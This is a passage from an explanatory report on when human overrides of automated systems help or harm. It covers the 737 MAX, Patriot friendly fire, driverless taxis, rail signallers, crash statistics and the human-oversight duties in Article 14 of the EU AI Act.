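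About 19 minutes before the crash, the car warned the same operator that the automation was disengaging, and she took control three seconds later. Her training evidently worked when the car announced a failure. In the crash, she failed to notice the danger, and noticing it depended on her looking at the road.

### The Boeing 737 MAX and the pilots assumed in its design

Lion Air flight 610, a Boeing 737 MAX, crashed off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, also a 737 MAX, crashed near Ejere on 10 March 2019, killing all 157. Both crews knew almost from take-off that something was wrong, so inattention does not explain the crashes. They struggled to work out which of several problems to deal with first.

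The MAX had larger engines than its predecessor, which tended to push its nose up when it was already flying at a steep angle to the airflow. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to counter this. When a single sensor indicated too steep an angle, even wrongly, MCAS moved the stabiliser, the horizontal surface on the tail, to push the nose down. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel, but MCAS started again five seconds later if the sensor still indicated too steep an angle.

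Boeing had considered that MCAS might activate when it should not. According to the NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), the company assumed that pilots would readily recognise the unwanted movement and could counter it with the ordinary controls, without exceptional skill or strength. It also assumed that they would act immediately to relieve the extra force on the control column and would follow memorised emergency procedures. US certification guidance allowed these assumptions, and Boeing used them for its other models too.

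On this basis, Boeing rated the hazard "major", below "hazardous" and "catastrophic". The rating helped determine how strict the safety requirements were for equipment, procedures and training, so the assumed override affected the aircraft's design long before any pilot had to perform it.

Boeing had pilots test the assumptions in a simulator. The experimenters moved the stabiliser as MCAS would, and the pilots felt the force on the column and saw the trim wheel turn. But the experimenters did not simulate the failed sensor that might cause the movement, so the pilots had a single, fairly clear problem to solve.

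On the real flights, the faulty sensor also set off other warnings. The captain's stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, started at take-off. The captain's speed and altitude readings disagreed with the first officer's, which set off two more alerts. MCAS began pushing the nose down only after the crew retracted the flaps, when they were already dealing with the apparent stall and the unreliable instruments.

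The Lion Air crew asked air traffic control for their altitude and speed. They countered the first nose-down movements and extended the flaps, which stopped MCAS for almost two minutes. After they retracted the flaps, MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times over the next six minutes. The crew countered each movement, though only partly for the last few. They had far more time than a driver gets, but they kept correcting the symptom and did not carry out the procedure for a runaway stabiliser, which includes cutting power to the stabiliser's motor.

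Pilots may have found it harder to recognise that procedure as the right one because the movement was not continuous. Boeing had concluded that pilots would recognise a continuous nose-down movement as a runaway, but MCAS stopped by itself after about ten seconds, responded to the pilots' switches, and then began again.

The Ethiopian crew got further. After the Lion Air crash, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had ordered a change to the flight manual, adding a description of the effects of a faulty sensor and an instruction to leave the motor switched off for the rest of the flight. The crew discussed the cutout switches and apparently used them. But the aircraft was already badly out of balance, so they had to keep pulling on the column to stay level. About half a minute before impact, the recorder showed brief electrical adjustments, consistent with someone having switched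 the motor back on. Five seconds later, MCAS pushed the nose down again. The crew had evidently understood much of the problem, but their intervention failed at the links of acting and taking effect.

The day before the crash, a different crew had saved the same Lion Air aircraft despite the same sensor fault and a stick shaker that was active throughout. After several nose-down movements, the captain noticed that the aircraft was adjusting its own stabiliser, so he cut off the stabiliser motor. When he switched it on again, the problem returned almost at once, and he cut it off for good. The crew then completed three emergency checklists and flew to their destination, adjusting the stabiliser by hand.

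This shows that a trained crew could recover from the failure, but it only weakly supports Boeing's assumptions. The NTSB found that the pilots on all three flights, including the one that landed safely, responded differently from how Boeing had assumed they would. Robert Sumwalt, then the NTSB's chairman, said that the crews in the two accidents "did not react in the ways Boeing and the FAA assumed they would", the Flight Safety Foundation reported.

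A 1996 FAA report had already warned that the many secondary alerts in some aircraft could make it hard for crews to identify the main failure. In 2002, the FAA and the industry concluded that they had no method for estimating how likely people were to make errors with a particular design. The NTSB also compared the two accidents with Air France 447, whose crew faced similarly confusing messages.

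In September 2019, the NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA. It asked the FAA to have Boeing reassess the MAX, taking into account all the alerts that a failure might cause, and change the design, procedures or training where pilots might not respond as assumed. It wanted makers of other large passenger aircraft to do the same, and it asked the FAA to notify foreign regulators. It also asked the FAA to develop proper methods for testing assumptions about pilots and write them into its rules, and to set standards for tools that show a crew which problem to deal with first and then require aircraft to have them. Most of these changes concern how engineers test and design an aircraft, and in the others training is only one of several possible remedies.

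### Patriot crews and friendly aircraft

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, crews of the US Army's Patriot, a ground-based system that shoots down aircraft and missiles, had to judge whether to accept the system's classification of what its radar detected. Patriots shot down a British and an American fighter in separate incidents, killing three aircrew, according to Fox News. A Patriot also wrongly tracked another US fighter, which bombed a radar in response.

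The U.S. Army Research Laboratory reported that shootdowns of friendly aircraft made up 18% of Patriot's engagements, which fits the published counts of two friendly aircraft and nine Iraqi missiles. The share of detected friendly aircraft that Patriot attacked must have been far smaller, but nobody can calculate it from the engagements alone.

The best-documented case involves a Royal Air Force Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on the night of 22 March. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the official inquiry. As the Tornado began its descent, the Patriot crew's screen showed a symbol for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, coming directly towards them. They sent an electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, but got no reply. They fired, and both men in the Tornado died.

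The crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire, or slightly less according to FlightGlobal. That is long compared with the time a driver gets, but waiting seemed dangerous because the supposed missile was heading for them. If they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. The inquiry found that the Army had trained Patriot crews to "react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system". It had also taught them to recognise generic threats rather than false alarms or Iraq's particular weapons.

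The crew's unanswered query was weaker evidence than it probably seemed, because the lack of a reply was already one of the features the computer used to identify a missile. The Tornado's transponder had a fault, probably a power failure that the cockpit instruments did not show. The missile battery also lacked the codes for a second, unencrypted query that all coalition aircraft used.

The computer's criteria for anti-radiation missiles were very broad because they covered models from around the world. Friendly aircraft greatly outnumbered such missiles, so even a low error rate could make most warnings false. Suppose a battery tracks 1,000 friendly aircraft for every real anti-radiation missile, and the criteria catch every missile but also fit 0.5% of the aircraft. Five of the six tracks carrying the missile symbol will then be friendly. A crew trained to trust the symbol had no reason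 to make this calculation and could not have found the true rates in the minute available.

This looks like a commission error, but it may not have been automation bias in Jovchevski and colleagues' sense, because the crew had little evidence against the classification. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, and they could reach their headquarters only by radio through another battery. According to The Cove, an Australian Army website for professional education, more complete information would have shown the Tornado flying with a second aircraft whose transponder worked. With that information, the crew would have been more likely to override the classification.

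*Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command concluded the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and in accordance with existing procedures and rules. The crew had followed their training, so more of the same training would hardly have helped. The failure was in the decision to fire, which both the training and the missing information made more likely.

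In 2005, a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, criticised how much the Army relied on Patriot's automation. MIT Technology Review quotes the task force's finding that "the operating protocol was largely automatic", and SpaceNews reports that the task force wanted operators to play a greater role in choosing targets. But a crew did decide to fire at the Tornado, so a greater role would have helped only if operators also had better information and permission to doubt the system.

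Some of the skills Patriot officers needed to keep track of aircraft had also weakened after 12 years of training mainly against ballistic missiles, according to an Army briefing covered in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003). About a decade later, DOT&E, the Pentagon's office for operational testing, reported that training still did not prepare operators for complex engagements, a problem it had also found in two earlier rounds of tests. Hawley, a psychologist who first worked with Patriot in the late 1970s, writes in a 2017 essay for CNAS, a Washington think tank, that the human side of automation is often the hardest to get right.

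### Remote staff of driverless taxis

A driverless taxi has no one on board who can take over, so any human override must be remote. What that person can do depends on whether they give advice as a remote assistant or steer and brake as a remote driver.

Communication delay matters much more for the remote driver. The camera image takes time to reach the driver and the command takes time to reach the car, and during the total delay $\delta$ a car at speed $v$ travels an extra distance of $v\delta$. With a half-second delay, that is about 10 metres at 45 mph and 2 metres at 10 mph. Drivers can learn with practice to allow for a steady delay, but they cannot shorten it, and they cannot intervene at all if the connection fails. Remote driving is therefore easier to justify for moving a stuck car slowly than for rescuing one in fast traffic.

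For an assistant advising a stationary car, half a second hardly matters. The longer delay may be the wait for someone to become free, which depends on how many cars each person serves. Suppose that each of $N$ cars asks for help $r$ times an hour at random, and that each request takes $m$ hours on average. One assistant is then busy for a share $\rho=Nrm$ of the time, and if the length of requests varies in the way that simple queueing models assume, the average wait is

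$$\frac{\rho\,m}{1-\rho}.$$

If each car needs help once an hour and each request takes a minute, an assistant with 30 cars is busy half the time, and cars wait one minute on average. With 50 cars, the average wait is five minutes. Waits are much less common when assistants share the work. If ten assistants jointly serve 300 cars, each is still busy half the time, but only about 4% of requests have to wait.

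The number of cars per assistant is therefore a poor measure of the service unless one also knows how often the cars request help, how long each request takes and whether the staff share the work. Real requests also come in bursts. If a power cut puts out a city's traffic lights and all 300 cars request help at once, ten assistants need half an hour to answer them. An operator can prepare for this by using cars that stop somewhere harmless while they wait.

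An assistant who mostly approves the car's proposals has a veto, which carries a risk of automation bias. More importantly, an assistant who responds only to requests will not learn of a failure that the car does not report. In Tempe, Uber's car did not identify an emergency until 1.2 seconds before impact. A car with the same software would have had no reason to send a request before then, which would have left even a perfectly trained assistant no time to respond.

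### Rail signallers who intervene all the time

Some professionals routinely override automation, apparently without much trouble. Balfe, Sharples and Wilson (2018), in *Understanding Is Key*, observed railway signallers in four British control centres using Automated Route Setting, software that sets train routes from the timetable and decides which late trains go first. The software does not indicate which route it will set next, so signallers have to anticipate it. They can switch it off, block it on one section of track or set a route before it does.

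All 21 signallers had used the system for at least five years. An observer sat with them in 24 sessions of 90 minutes each and recorded what they were doing every five seconds. On average, they spent 48% of the time monitoring, 9% intervening and 22% on things unrelated to signalling, such as chatting or reading a newspaper. Each intervention took about eight seconds, so the average signaller must have intervened about once every minute and a half.

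They tended to sit up and follow the screens closely before an intervention and to lean back at quieter times, but none left the desk for as long as three minutes. Varying their attention may have helped them avoid some of the fatigue that Mackworth's watchers suffered, although the study did not measure how many problems they missed.

The researchers gave signallers a questionnaire about the software and compared those who intervened least with those who intervened most at the same workstation. Those who intervened less agreed more strongly that they understood how the software worked and why it made its decisions, and they trusted it more overall. Laboratory studies have usually found that reliability and competence matter most for trust, but in this study understanding was the strongest factor.

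The evidence for this ranking is limited. The comparison involved eight signallers who intervened little and five who intervened a lot, and answers to one of the statements about reliability also differed between the groups. The researchers made 57 comparisons, covering 19 statements for each of three kinds of activity. Nine were significant at the 5% level, when about three would be expected by chance. The software had also run successfully for decades, so the signallers' views of its reliability may have differed too little to matter much.

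One signaller intervened far more on one day than on another at the same workstation, although it was reportedly running smoothly both times, so a person's rate of intervention is not a fixed trait. The study did not assess whether each intervention was right, and a low rate isn't necessarily good. An operator may leave the software alone because they understand it and know it will cope, or because they wrongly think they understand it and miss its mistakes.

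Even so, signallers have two probable advantages over the other operators. They intervene often enough to stay in practice and keep following the traffic, and most of their decisions concern delays rather than an imminent crash. An operator who may have to override a machine once in several years has neither.

### What training changes

Training can shorten the time people take to understand a problem, decide what to do and act. The first Lion Air crew knew a procedure that worked once they had recognised the problem. Training that covers how the automation reaches its decisions, as well as which buttons to press, should help people recognise such problems sooner, and the signallers' answers are consistent with this. Simulator exercises also need to include the alarms and misleading instruments that accompany such problems, or people will practise an easier task than the one they may face.

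Training is less effective at keeping operators' attention on a machine that seldom fails. Uber's operator had practised for a pedestrian like the one she hit, but on a closed track where she knew something would happen. Supervision can do more to keep operators attentive, because an employer can see whether someone is watching and respond the same day. Training cannot supply information that the machine does not display, or extend the time before impact. It can also do harm if, as with Patriot, it teaches people to trust a system when they should question it.

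Uber's response to the crash reflects these limits. When it resumed testing in December 2018, it had expanded its training on distraction and emergency manoeuvres, but had also put a second person back in each car. A new camera system alerted drivers who looked away for several seconds and reported them to a supervisor. Uber kept Volvo's emergency braking on, stopped suppressing its own, and limited the cars to 25 mph. With the Tempe car's maximum braking, a car needs about 7 metres to stop from that speed, compared with 21 metres from 44 mph.

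Uber also changed the software so that it retained an object's earlier positions and allowed for pedestrians crossing anywhere. In the company's simulation of the Tempe crash, the new version recognised the woman as a pedestrian 88 metres away and braked in time without the operator's help. This is good evidence that Uber had fixed the faults investigators found, but much weaker evidence that the software could handle hazards the engineers had not yet encountered. For those, Uber still relied on the two people in the car.

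## When an override adds safety and when it does harm

As self-driving software such as Uber's improves, the people in the car can add less to safety. Eventually they may do more harm than good, because people sometimes take over when the software was about to do the right thing.

### The argument premise by premise

The case for keeping an override depends on five premises:

1. The system sometimes errs.
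2. The person notices when it does.
3. The person acts in time.
4. The person's action is better than what the system would have done.
5. The person seldom intervenes when the system was right.

Every system in use sometimes makes errors, so the error rate matters. People are most likely to notice an error if they are already following the task, as Britain's rail signallers do, or if the machine alerts them that they need to step in. They are least likely to notice when a reliable machine fails without an alert. They can usually act in time if the process can wait, for example when a driverless taxi has already stopped or a proposal takes effect only once someone approves it, but on a fast road they may have only two or three seconds.

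Even a timely override can make things worse. It improves on the automated system only if the person has information the system lacks or can do something it cannot. A driver who sees a stopped car that the cruise control ignores has such information. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had little information beyond what their computer gave them. The Air France co-pilot would have done better to leave the controls almost alone.

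People are probably least likely to intervene wrongly when they understand the machine and have to act deliberately to take over. This premise is the hardest to check because needless interventions that cause no harm usually go unrecorded.

### Putting the argument in a formula

Let $q$ be the chance that the system is wrong in a given case, and $c$ the chance that the person then repairs the error in time. Let $f$ be the chance that the person intervenes wrongly when the system is right. If a repaired error avoids a loss $L$ and a wrong intervention causes a loss $M$, the override helps when

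$$q\,c\,L > (1-q)\,f\,M.$$

The left side is the average loss the person prevents per case, and the right side is the average loss the person causes per case. $c$ is the share of the system's errors that the person notices, acts on in time and responds to with a better action. If people notice 80% of errors, act in time on 70% of those, and choose a better action in 90% of those cases, $c$ is about 0.5.

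Rearranging gives the highest rate of wrong interventions at which the override still helps:

$$f < \frac{q}{1-q}\,c\,\frac{L}{M}.$$

| System's error rate ($q$) | Errors repaired ($c$) | Loss avoided relative to loss caused ($L/M$) | Limit on wrong interventions ($f$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 50% | 1 | 0.05%, or 1 in 2,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30% | 1 | 0.003%, or 1 in 33,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30% | 1,000 | 3%, or 1 in 33 |

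The first two rows apply to a driver who can steer and brake in fast traffic, where a needless swerve may be as deadly as the error it was meant to correct. The last row applies to someone who can only stop a slow machine, such as a driver who stops a self-parking car by letting go of the key fob. A needless stop wastes a few seconds, so the override is worth having even if people use it wrongly quite often.

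The formula leaves out cases where a person responds to a real error by making it worse. One can subtract those cases from $c$, which could then be negative.

It also treats $q$ as fixed, although adding an override can raise it. Ford relied on the driver to respond to stationary vehicles when the car was travelling above 65 mph, and Uber suppressed hard braking for a second partly so that its operator could act. Boeing rated a fault in MCAS as less severe because it expected pilots to correct it. In each case, engineers accepted a less capable or less protected machine because they counted on a person to intervene. An override can therefore satisfy the inequality even though the whole design is more dangerous than it would have been if the engineers had assumed that nobody would help.

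### Why people repair fewer errors as systems improve

Suppose a system makes 100 errors in 100,000 cases, of which 60 are obvious and 40 are subtle. A person repairs 70% of the obvious errors and 20% of the subtle ones, for a total of 50, so $c$, the share of errors repaired, is 0.5. Engineers then remove 90% of the errors. They find the obvious ones more easily, so 2 obvious errors and 8 subtle ones remain. The person is as alert and skilled as before but now repairs only 3 of the 10 errors, so $c$ falls to 0.3.

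If this person also intervenes wrongly once in every 10,000 cases, and all losses are equal, the override prevents 50 losses and causes 10 with the old system. With the new system, it prevents 3 and still causes 10. The new system is much safer with or without the person. When the person is present, it reduces total losses from 60 to 17, but removing the person would reduce them further, to 10.

Real people would not stay as alert. They check a machine less as its failures become rarer, and they get less practice at correcting it, so $c$ probably falls further than in the example. There is less reason to expect the rate of wrong interventions to fall. Growing trust may make people less inclined to interfere on purpose, but they can press the wrong pedal by accident just as easily in a reliable car as in an unreliable one.

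### Disuse and algorithm aversion

*Humans and Automation* (Parasuraman and Riley, 1997) uses "disuse" to mean neglecting or underusing automation, and names false alarms as a common cause. Disuse can do more damage than a single wrong intervention. A driver who switches off a collision warning after a week of false alarms will also miss every correct warning it would have given later.

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) studied a related habit in *Algorithm Aversion*, using experiments in which people could stake a bonus on their own forecasts or a statistical model's, for example of how well business students would do. People who had watched the model make forecasts, and seen it err, were less likely to choose it, even when they had also seen it outperform a person. In later experiments, the same researchers found that people were more willing to use an imperfect model if they could adjust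 its forecasts, even slightly.

This aversion is not universal. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found in *Algorithm Appreciation* that people often gave advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. The difference may depend on whether people have seen the algorithm make errors. If so, showing trainees an aid's failures, which makes them check more thoroughly, could also make them reject more of its correct advice. None of these experiments involved a driver with two seconds to act, so they don't provide a value of $f$ for driving.

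### Crashes after a person took over

Some road data exist, but they are hard to interpret. *Crash Scenarios Involving Supervised Automation (Human Factors Concerns for L2-L5)* (Espeland, 2026), a presentation by an NHTSA analyst, sorted 1,493 crashes of automated vehicles by type. Among sideswipes between vehicles going the same way, the automated car struck the other vehicle in 8 of 24 crashes where a safety driver had deliberately switched the automation off, and in 8 of 242 crashes with no safety driver aboard.

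The tenfold difference between a third and 3% does not mean that taking over made a collision more likely, because safety drivers often take over after trouble has begun. Many of the driverless cars were standing still when another vehicle hit them, in some cases because a passenger had opened a door into traffic. The data also include only crashes, so they omit every intervention that prevented one. Espeland makes no claim about safety from these counts.

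To estimate $f$, researchers would need to record all interventions and simulate what the car would have done without each one.

A crash in Katy, Texas, on 19 June 2026 shows how large $M$ can be. A Tesla Model 3 with FSD engaged was travelling along a residential street with a 30 mph limit, towards a junction where all traffic had to turn right. The NTSB's preliminary report, *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), states that, according to the car's data, the driver overrode FSD by pressing the accelerator to 100%. The car went straight on and hit a house at more than 70 mph, killing a person inside. A car at 70 mph has over five times the kinetic energy it has at 30 mph.

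The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause, and its findings may change. The Next Web's *The driver who crashed a Tesla into a Texas home* goes further, summarising the report as blaming the driver and not FSD. The article also reports that the driver told police he had passed out, and that his phone contained searches for "Tesla FSD not aggressive enough". The car treated the pedal press as a command, whether he pressed it on purpose or his foot pressed it when he was in no state to make a decision.

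The preliminary report also does not establish what FSD would have done at the junction. If it would have slowed down and turned, the driver's input was the worst kind of wrong intervention. A single crash does not show how often such interventions happen.

### Whether partial automation reduces crashes

The formula compares a machine with and without a person to correct it. Crash statistics seldom include that comparison, and it would be of little use for a Level 2 feature because the car would soon crash without a driver. It is more useful to compare the crash rate of people supervising such a feature with that of people driving by hand with automatic emergency braking.

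An early bulletin from the Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), the sister organisation of the IIHS, reported signs that ProPILOT Assist, Nissan's Level 2 feature, was preventing crashes. HLDI's 2021 study of insurance claims for Nissan Rogues did not confirm this (IIHS, 2024). Claims for damage to other people's property were 8% lower for cars with collision warnings and automatic emergency braking, but ProPILOT Assist brought no further reduction. Claims data could easily hide a benefit on motorways, because they include many minor bumps in places where nobody would use such a feature.

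*Convenience or safety system?* (Cicchino, 2024) examines police-reported crashes from 17 states, limited to the types that partial automation might prevent. The table compares Nissan Rogues that had ProPILOT Assist with Rogues that had only the corresponding crash avoidance features.

| Type of crash | Motorways and similar roads | Roads with limits up to 35 mph |
|---|---|---|
| Rogue hits the vehicle ahead | 26% lower | 43% lower |
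| Rogue leaves its lane unintentionally | 25% lower | 31% lower |

The feature may not be what caused the reductions on motorways, because the reductions are larger on slow roads, where drivers rarely use it. Both motorway results are also on the border of statistical significance. Cicchino suspects that other differences between the cars or their owners are responsible. One could be better headlights, because the difference in lane departures on motorways was greater in the dark. In a similar comparison of BMWs, partial automation made no significant difference to lane departures.

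The check on slow roads is inconclusive because the mileage data did not separate types of road. If owners of cars with ProPILOT Assist do more of their driving on motorways, they will have fewer crashes on slow roads per mile driven overall, even if the feature has no effect. The study would then understate the feature's benefit on motorways.

The study also recorded which cars had the feature, but not whether it was on. In an earlier trial that Cicchino cites, drivers used Volvo's equivalent for between 8% and 20% of their motorway miles on average. If drivers use a feature for 20% of those miles, and it halves the risk or raises it by half while it is on, their motorway crashes change by only 10%. The equipped Rogues had 69 lane-departure crashes, too few for the study to reliably detect a change that small. The cars were also early models, and newer systems may do better or worse.

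Even a very good feature could prevent only a small share of all crashes. In 2021, the relevant types of crash on interstate highways made up 6% of the crashes US police recorded, and automatic emergency braking already prevents some crashes of these types.

WDBO reports that NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy called hands-free systems "convenience features rather than safety enhancements" at the hearing on the Ford crashes. The studies support her in that nobody has convincingly shown a safety benefit, but they do not rule one out or show that partial automation causes more crashes than it prevents.

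### How driverless taxis compare with human drivers

In a 2025 peer-reviewed paper, Kusano and others at Waymo, the largest US operator of driverless taxis, compared 56.7 million driverless miles with human driving in the same areas. According to Waymo's summary of the paper, its cars had 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections and 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians than human drivers over the same distance.

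Waymo itself has since published newer figures. By the end of June 2026, its cars had covered 271.3 million driverless miles, with 82% fewer injury crashes than its human benchmark and 95% fewer crashes that caused serious injury or death, according to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*.

Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) independently compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers in *Rise of the machines*, a report from the IIHS. They read the description of each crash and judged whether an ordinary driver would have reported it to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer reportable crashes per mile than human drivers. They ran into the back of another vehicle 91% less often. Other vehicles also ran into the back of Waymo's cars 40% less often, although critics might expect a cautious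 car to provoke such crashes by braking unexpectedly.

The results behind this average differ widely between cities. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) puts the reduction at 76% in Phoenix and 35% in San Francisco, while in Austin the rate was 4% higher on a small sample. The overall estimate is based on 64 driverless crashes.

The size of Waymo's advantage also depends on how many human crashes go unreported. For the period to December 2025, Waymo reports 0.71 injury crashes per million miles for its cars and 3.90 for human drivers. The human figure includes an adjustment for injury crashes that people never report to the police, which a national estimate puts at 32%. Without that adjustment, the human figure would be about 2.65, and Waymo's rate would be 73% lower than the human rate instead of 82% lower. The adjustment is reasonable, and the advantage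 is large even without it.

Empty cars complicate the injury figures further because they have no occupants to hurt. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, found that 52% of driverless cars that crashed were empty. Among crashes serious enough to meet a common threshold, 28% of those involving driverless cars caused an injury, compared with 66% for human drivers. The share was 44% for driverless cars with someone aboard, and Jang calculates that empty cars account for about 42% of the gap between driverless cars and human drivers. Driverless taxis also drive extra miles to reach their passengers, so they would probably compare less favourably per trip than per mile.

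Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports the objection that the human benchmark includes old cars without modern safety features. Insurance data suggest that the age of the cars makes little difference. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a study of 25.3 million Waymo miles, which found 92% fewer injury claims than for drivers in general and 90% fewer than for drivers of the newest cars.

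Deaths are too rare to compare yet. The US has a little over one road death per 100 million miles driven, so 271 million miles of average driving would lead to only about three. The record also comes almost entirely from city streets that Waymo had mapped beforehand. It can't be extended to motorways or to other companies, most of which don't publish their mileage.

These studies compare driverless cars with ordinary drivers, so they don't measure what a safety driver would add to the same car. Of the 89 police-reportable crashes that the IIHS attributed to Waymo, 25 happened under supervision, but we can't calculate a crash rate from them without the supervised mileage. Even with that mileage, comparing supervised and driverless crash rates could mislead, because companies tend to supervise cars where the software is newest.

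### The case for skipping shared control

Some developers conclude that a car should either leave the driving to a person or do all of it. Google, where Waymo began, tested a motorway feature that employees had to supervise, and dropped it after some of them stopped paying attention. Missy Cummings, an engineering professor quoted by WDBO, argues that drivers who are allowed to take their hands off the wheel will probably take their minds off driving too.

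The evidence gives this position some support. Partial automation has no proven benefit, while Waymo's driverless cars appear to crash much less than human drivers do. But someone driving between cities in their own car can't use a city taxi in place of a Level 2 feature. Without shared control, they would have to drive by hand until a car can manage the whole motorway journey. Waymo's success also doesn't justify letting other cars drive unsupervised, because it depends on the sensors and software in Waymo's cars and on the company choosing where they go.

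People still affect safety when developers skip shared control, because engineers decide when a car is ready to drive alone, and they can decide too early.

### The case for keeping people as a check

A person who can override the system is most valuable when nobody knows its error rate $q$ well. New software has a short track record, and an update or unfamiliar weather can raise the error rate of a system that used to be reliable. If engineers believe that a system fails once in 10,000 cases but it fails once in 100, an override they thought useless may prevent a lot of harm.

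An override also adds more safety when people and machines fail in different cases. A driver who can read a police officer's gestures is a useful check on a car that can't. Fog makes it harder for both the driver and the camera to see, so the driver is a weaker check in conditions where the car is more likely to fail.

Crash statistics also leave out the errors that people correct every day. In the roughly 6,200 Level 2 takeovers that Wang and Zhou studied, drivers who braked or steered usually started before the system switched off. Many of those interventions were probably unnecessary, but taking the driver out of such cars would be dangerous.

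People can also oversee a whole fleet. A faulty update could introduce the same error into thousands of cars overnight, whereas human drivers do not all make the same mistake at once. Staff who see a pattern in the crash reports can withdraw the update or suspend the service. This is one of the more promising forms of override because staff have hours to investigate instead of seconds, but it depends on someone looking for patterns and having the authority to stop the service.

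### Designs that make better use of people

One way to keep a person active is to reverse the roles, so that the person drives and the machine intervenes, as with automatic emergency braking. In Cicchino's study, Nissan Rogues with collision warnings and automatic emergency braking had 49% fewer rear-end crashes on motorways than Rogues without them. Claims Journal's *HLDI* (2026) reports that such features reduced insurance claims for Mazdas from model years 2015 to 2023, and that the benefits grew as Mazda combined and updated the features.

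The same formula applies, with the driver's error rate as $q$. The machine has an advantage as a supervisor because its monitoring doesn't get worse when errors are rare. Its wrong interventions still matter, which is why engineers worry so much about needless braking.

If the machine does the driving, it can stop the car by itself before it asks for help. This stop, called a minimal risk manoeuvre, removes most of the time pressure, provided the car is somewhere safe. A person can then look at the scene and decide what to do next, so $c$ rises and $M$ falls.

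Designers can also give people more freedom to make a machine safer than to make it more dangerous. For example, anyone might be allowed to stop a car immediately, but full acceleration on a 30 mph street could require confirmation. The forecasting experiments suggest that people may accept such limits, since being able to adjust a model even slightly made them more willing to use it.

Such limits can do harm if the machine is wrong about the situation. A driver may need to accelerate hard, for instance to clear a railway crossing. In each of the two 737 MAX crashes, MCAS worked against the pilots because of faulty data from a single sensor. A machine that can block a person's command therefore needs better evidence than a single sensor provides, and the person needs a simple way to switch it off and keep it off.

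## Human oversight in law and the assignment of blame

When an automated system does harm, people tend to blame whoever could have stopped it, even if that person had little chance of doing so. Legislators decide what such a person must be able to do, while prosecutors, judges and juries decide whom to hold responsible for the harm when the override fails.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act deals with overrides and names automation bias. According to *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025), it appears to be the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias.

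### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 covers AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Some do sensitive work in listed areas such as employment, education and law enforcement. Others are products, or safety components of products, that already need safety approval. The provider, the company that develops the system, must design it so that people can oversee it effectively. The text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page lists what the overseers must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate", but places no duty on them.

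Overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits and monitor it for anomalies. A provider can help them understand the limits by describing them precisely. Ford's manual did not do this for the system's response to stationary vehicles when the car is travelling at high speed. Monitoring is harder, especially when the system rarely fails. A provider can build in alerts for detected faults, but these don't help when a failure goes undetected by the system.

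The provider must also enable overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias. This is easy to do but probably achieves little. The students in Skitka's study still followed many wrong prompts after learning about this kind of error.

Overseers must be able to interpret the output correctly, and to disregard, override or reverse it "in any particular situation". The time they have to do so varies widely. A recruiter can take an hour to disregard a ranking of applicants, and an official can reverse the refusal of a benefit weeks later, but nobody can reverse a missile launch. When a person has only seconds to act, no provider can guarantee that they will override the system in time.

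Finally, they must be able to stop the system "in a safe state", using a button or something similar. This is mostly an engineering duty and the easiest to meet, provided a safe state exists. An aircraft in flight, unlike recruitment software, cannot stop safely at any moment. Even when a safe stop is possible, somebody has to notice that it is needed.

Article 14 has a stricter rule for systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. If each of them independently accepted 40% of false matches, both would accept only 16%. The real improvement would be smaller, because a close resemblance that fools one checker is likely to fool the other. The rule does not apply to policing, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law.

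### Providers, deployers and the postponed dates

The deployer, the organisation that uses the system, has its own duties, which the European Commission's *Article 26* page sets out. It must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also monitor the system, suspend its use if it may present a serious risk, and keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months.

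Laux and Ruschemeier argue that this division does not match the causes of automation bias. The provider must enable awareness of the bias, but the bias occurs in the deployer's workplace, and some of its causes are organisational. Suppose a hospital gives its radiologists 90 seconds for each scan. The software company can warn them about automation bias but cannot give them more time. The deployer's duty to provide "necessary support" might cover this, although the Act does not specify how much time is enough.

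They also doubt that authorities can enforce the duty, because proving automation bias requires knowing what the right decision would have been, and for many decisions, such as whom to hire, nobody knows. They suggest that the technical standards being written for the Act should refer to current research on the bias. Experiments with planted errors would avoid the problem of proof.

None of these duties applies yet. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems in the listed areas and to 2 August 2028 for those in regulated products. The original date for the listed areas was 2 August 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The regulation's stated reasons are delays to the standards and to national arrangements for assessing systems. Systems on the market before the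 new dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A private employer could therefore use a recruitment tool released before 2 December 2027 for years without Article 14 ever applying to it.

Article 14 does not apply directly to cars. Under the amended text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), only a few of the Act's provisions cover the product group that includes motor vehicles. Those who write EU vehicle rules must take the requirements for high-risk systems into account, so a carmaker's duties come from vehicle law, including the UN regulations. The Act's definition of a deployer excludes personal, non-professional use, so the Act does not require anyone to train or supervise the private owner of a Level 2 car.

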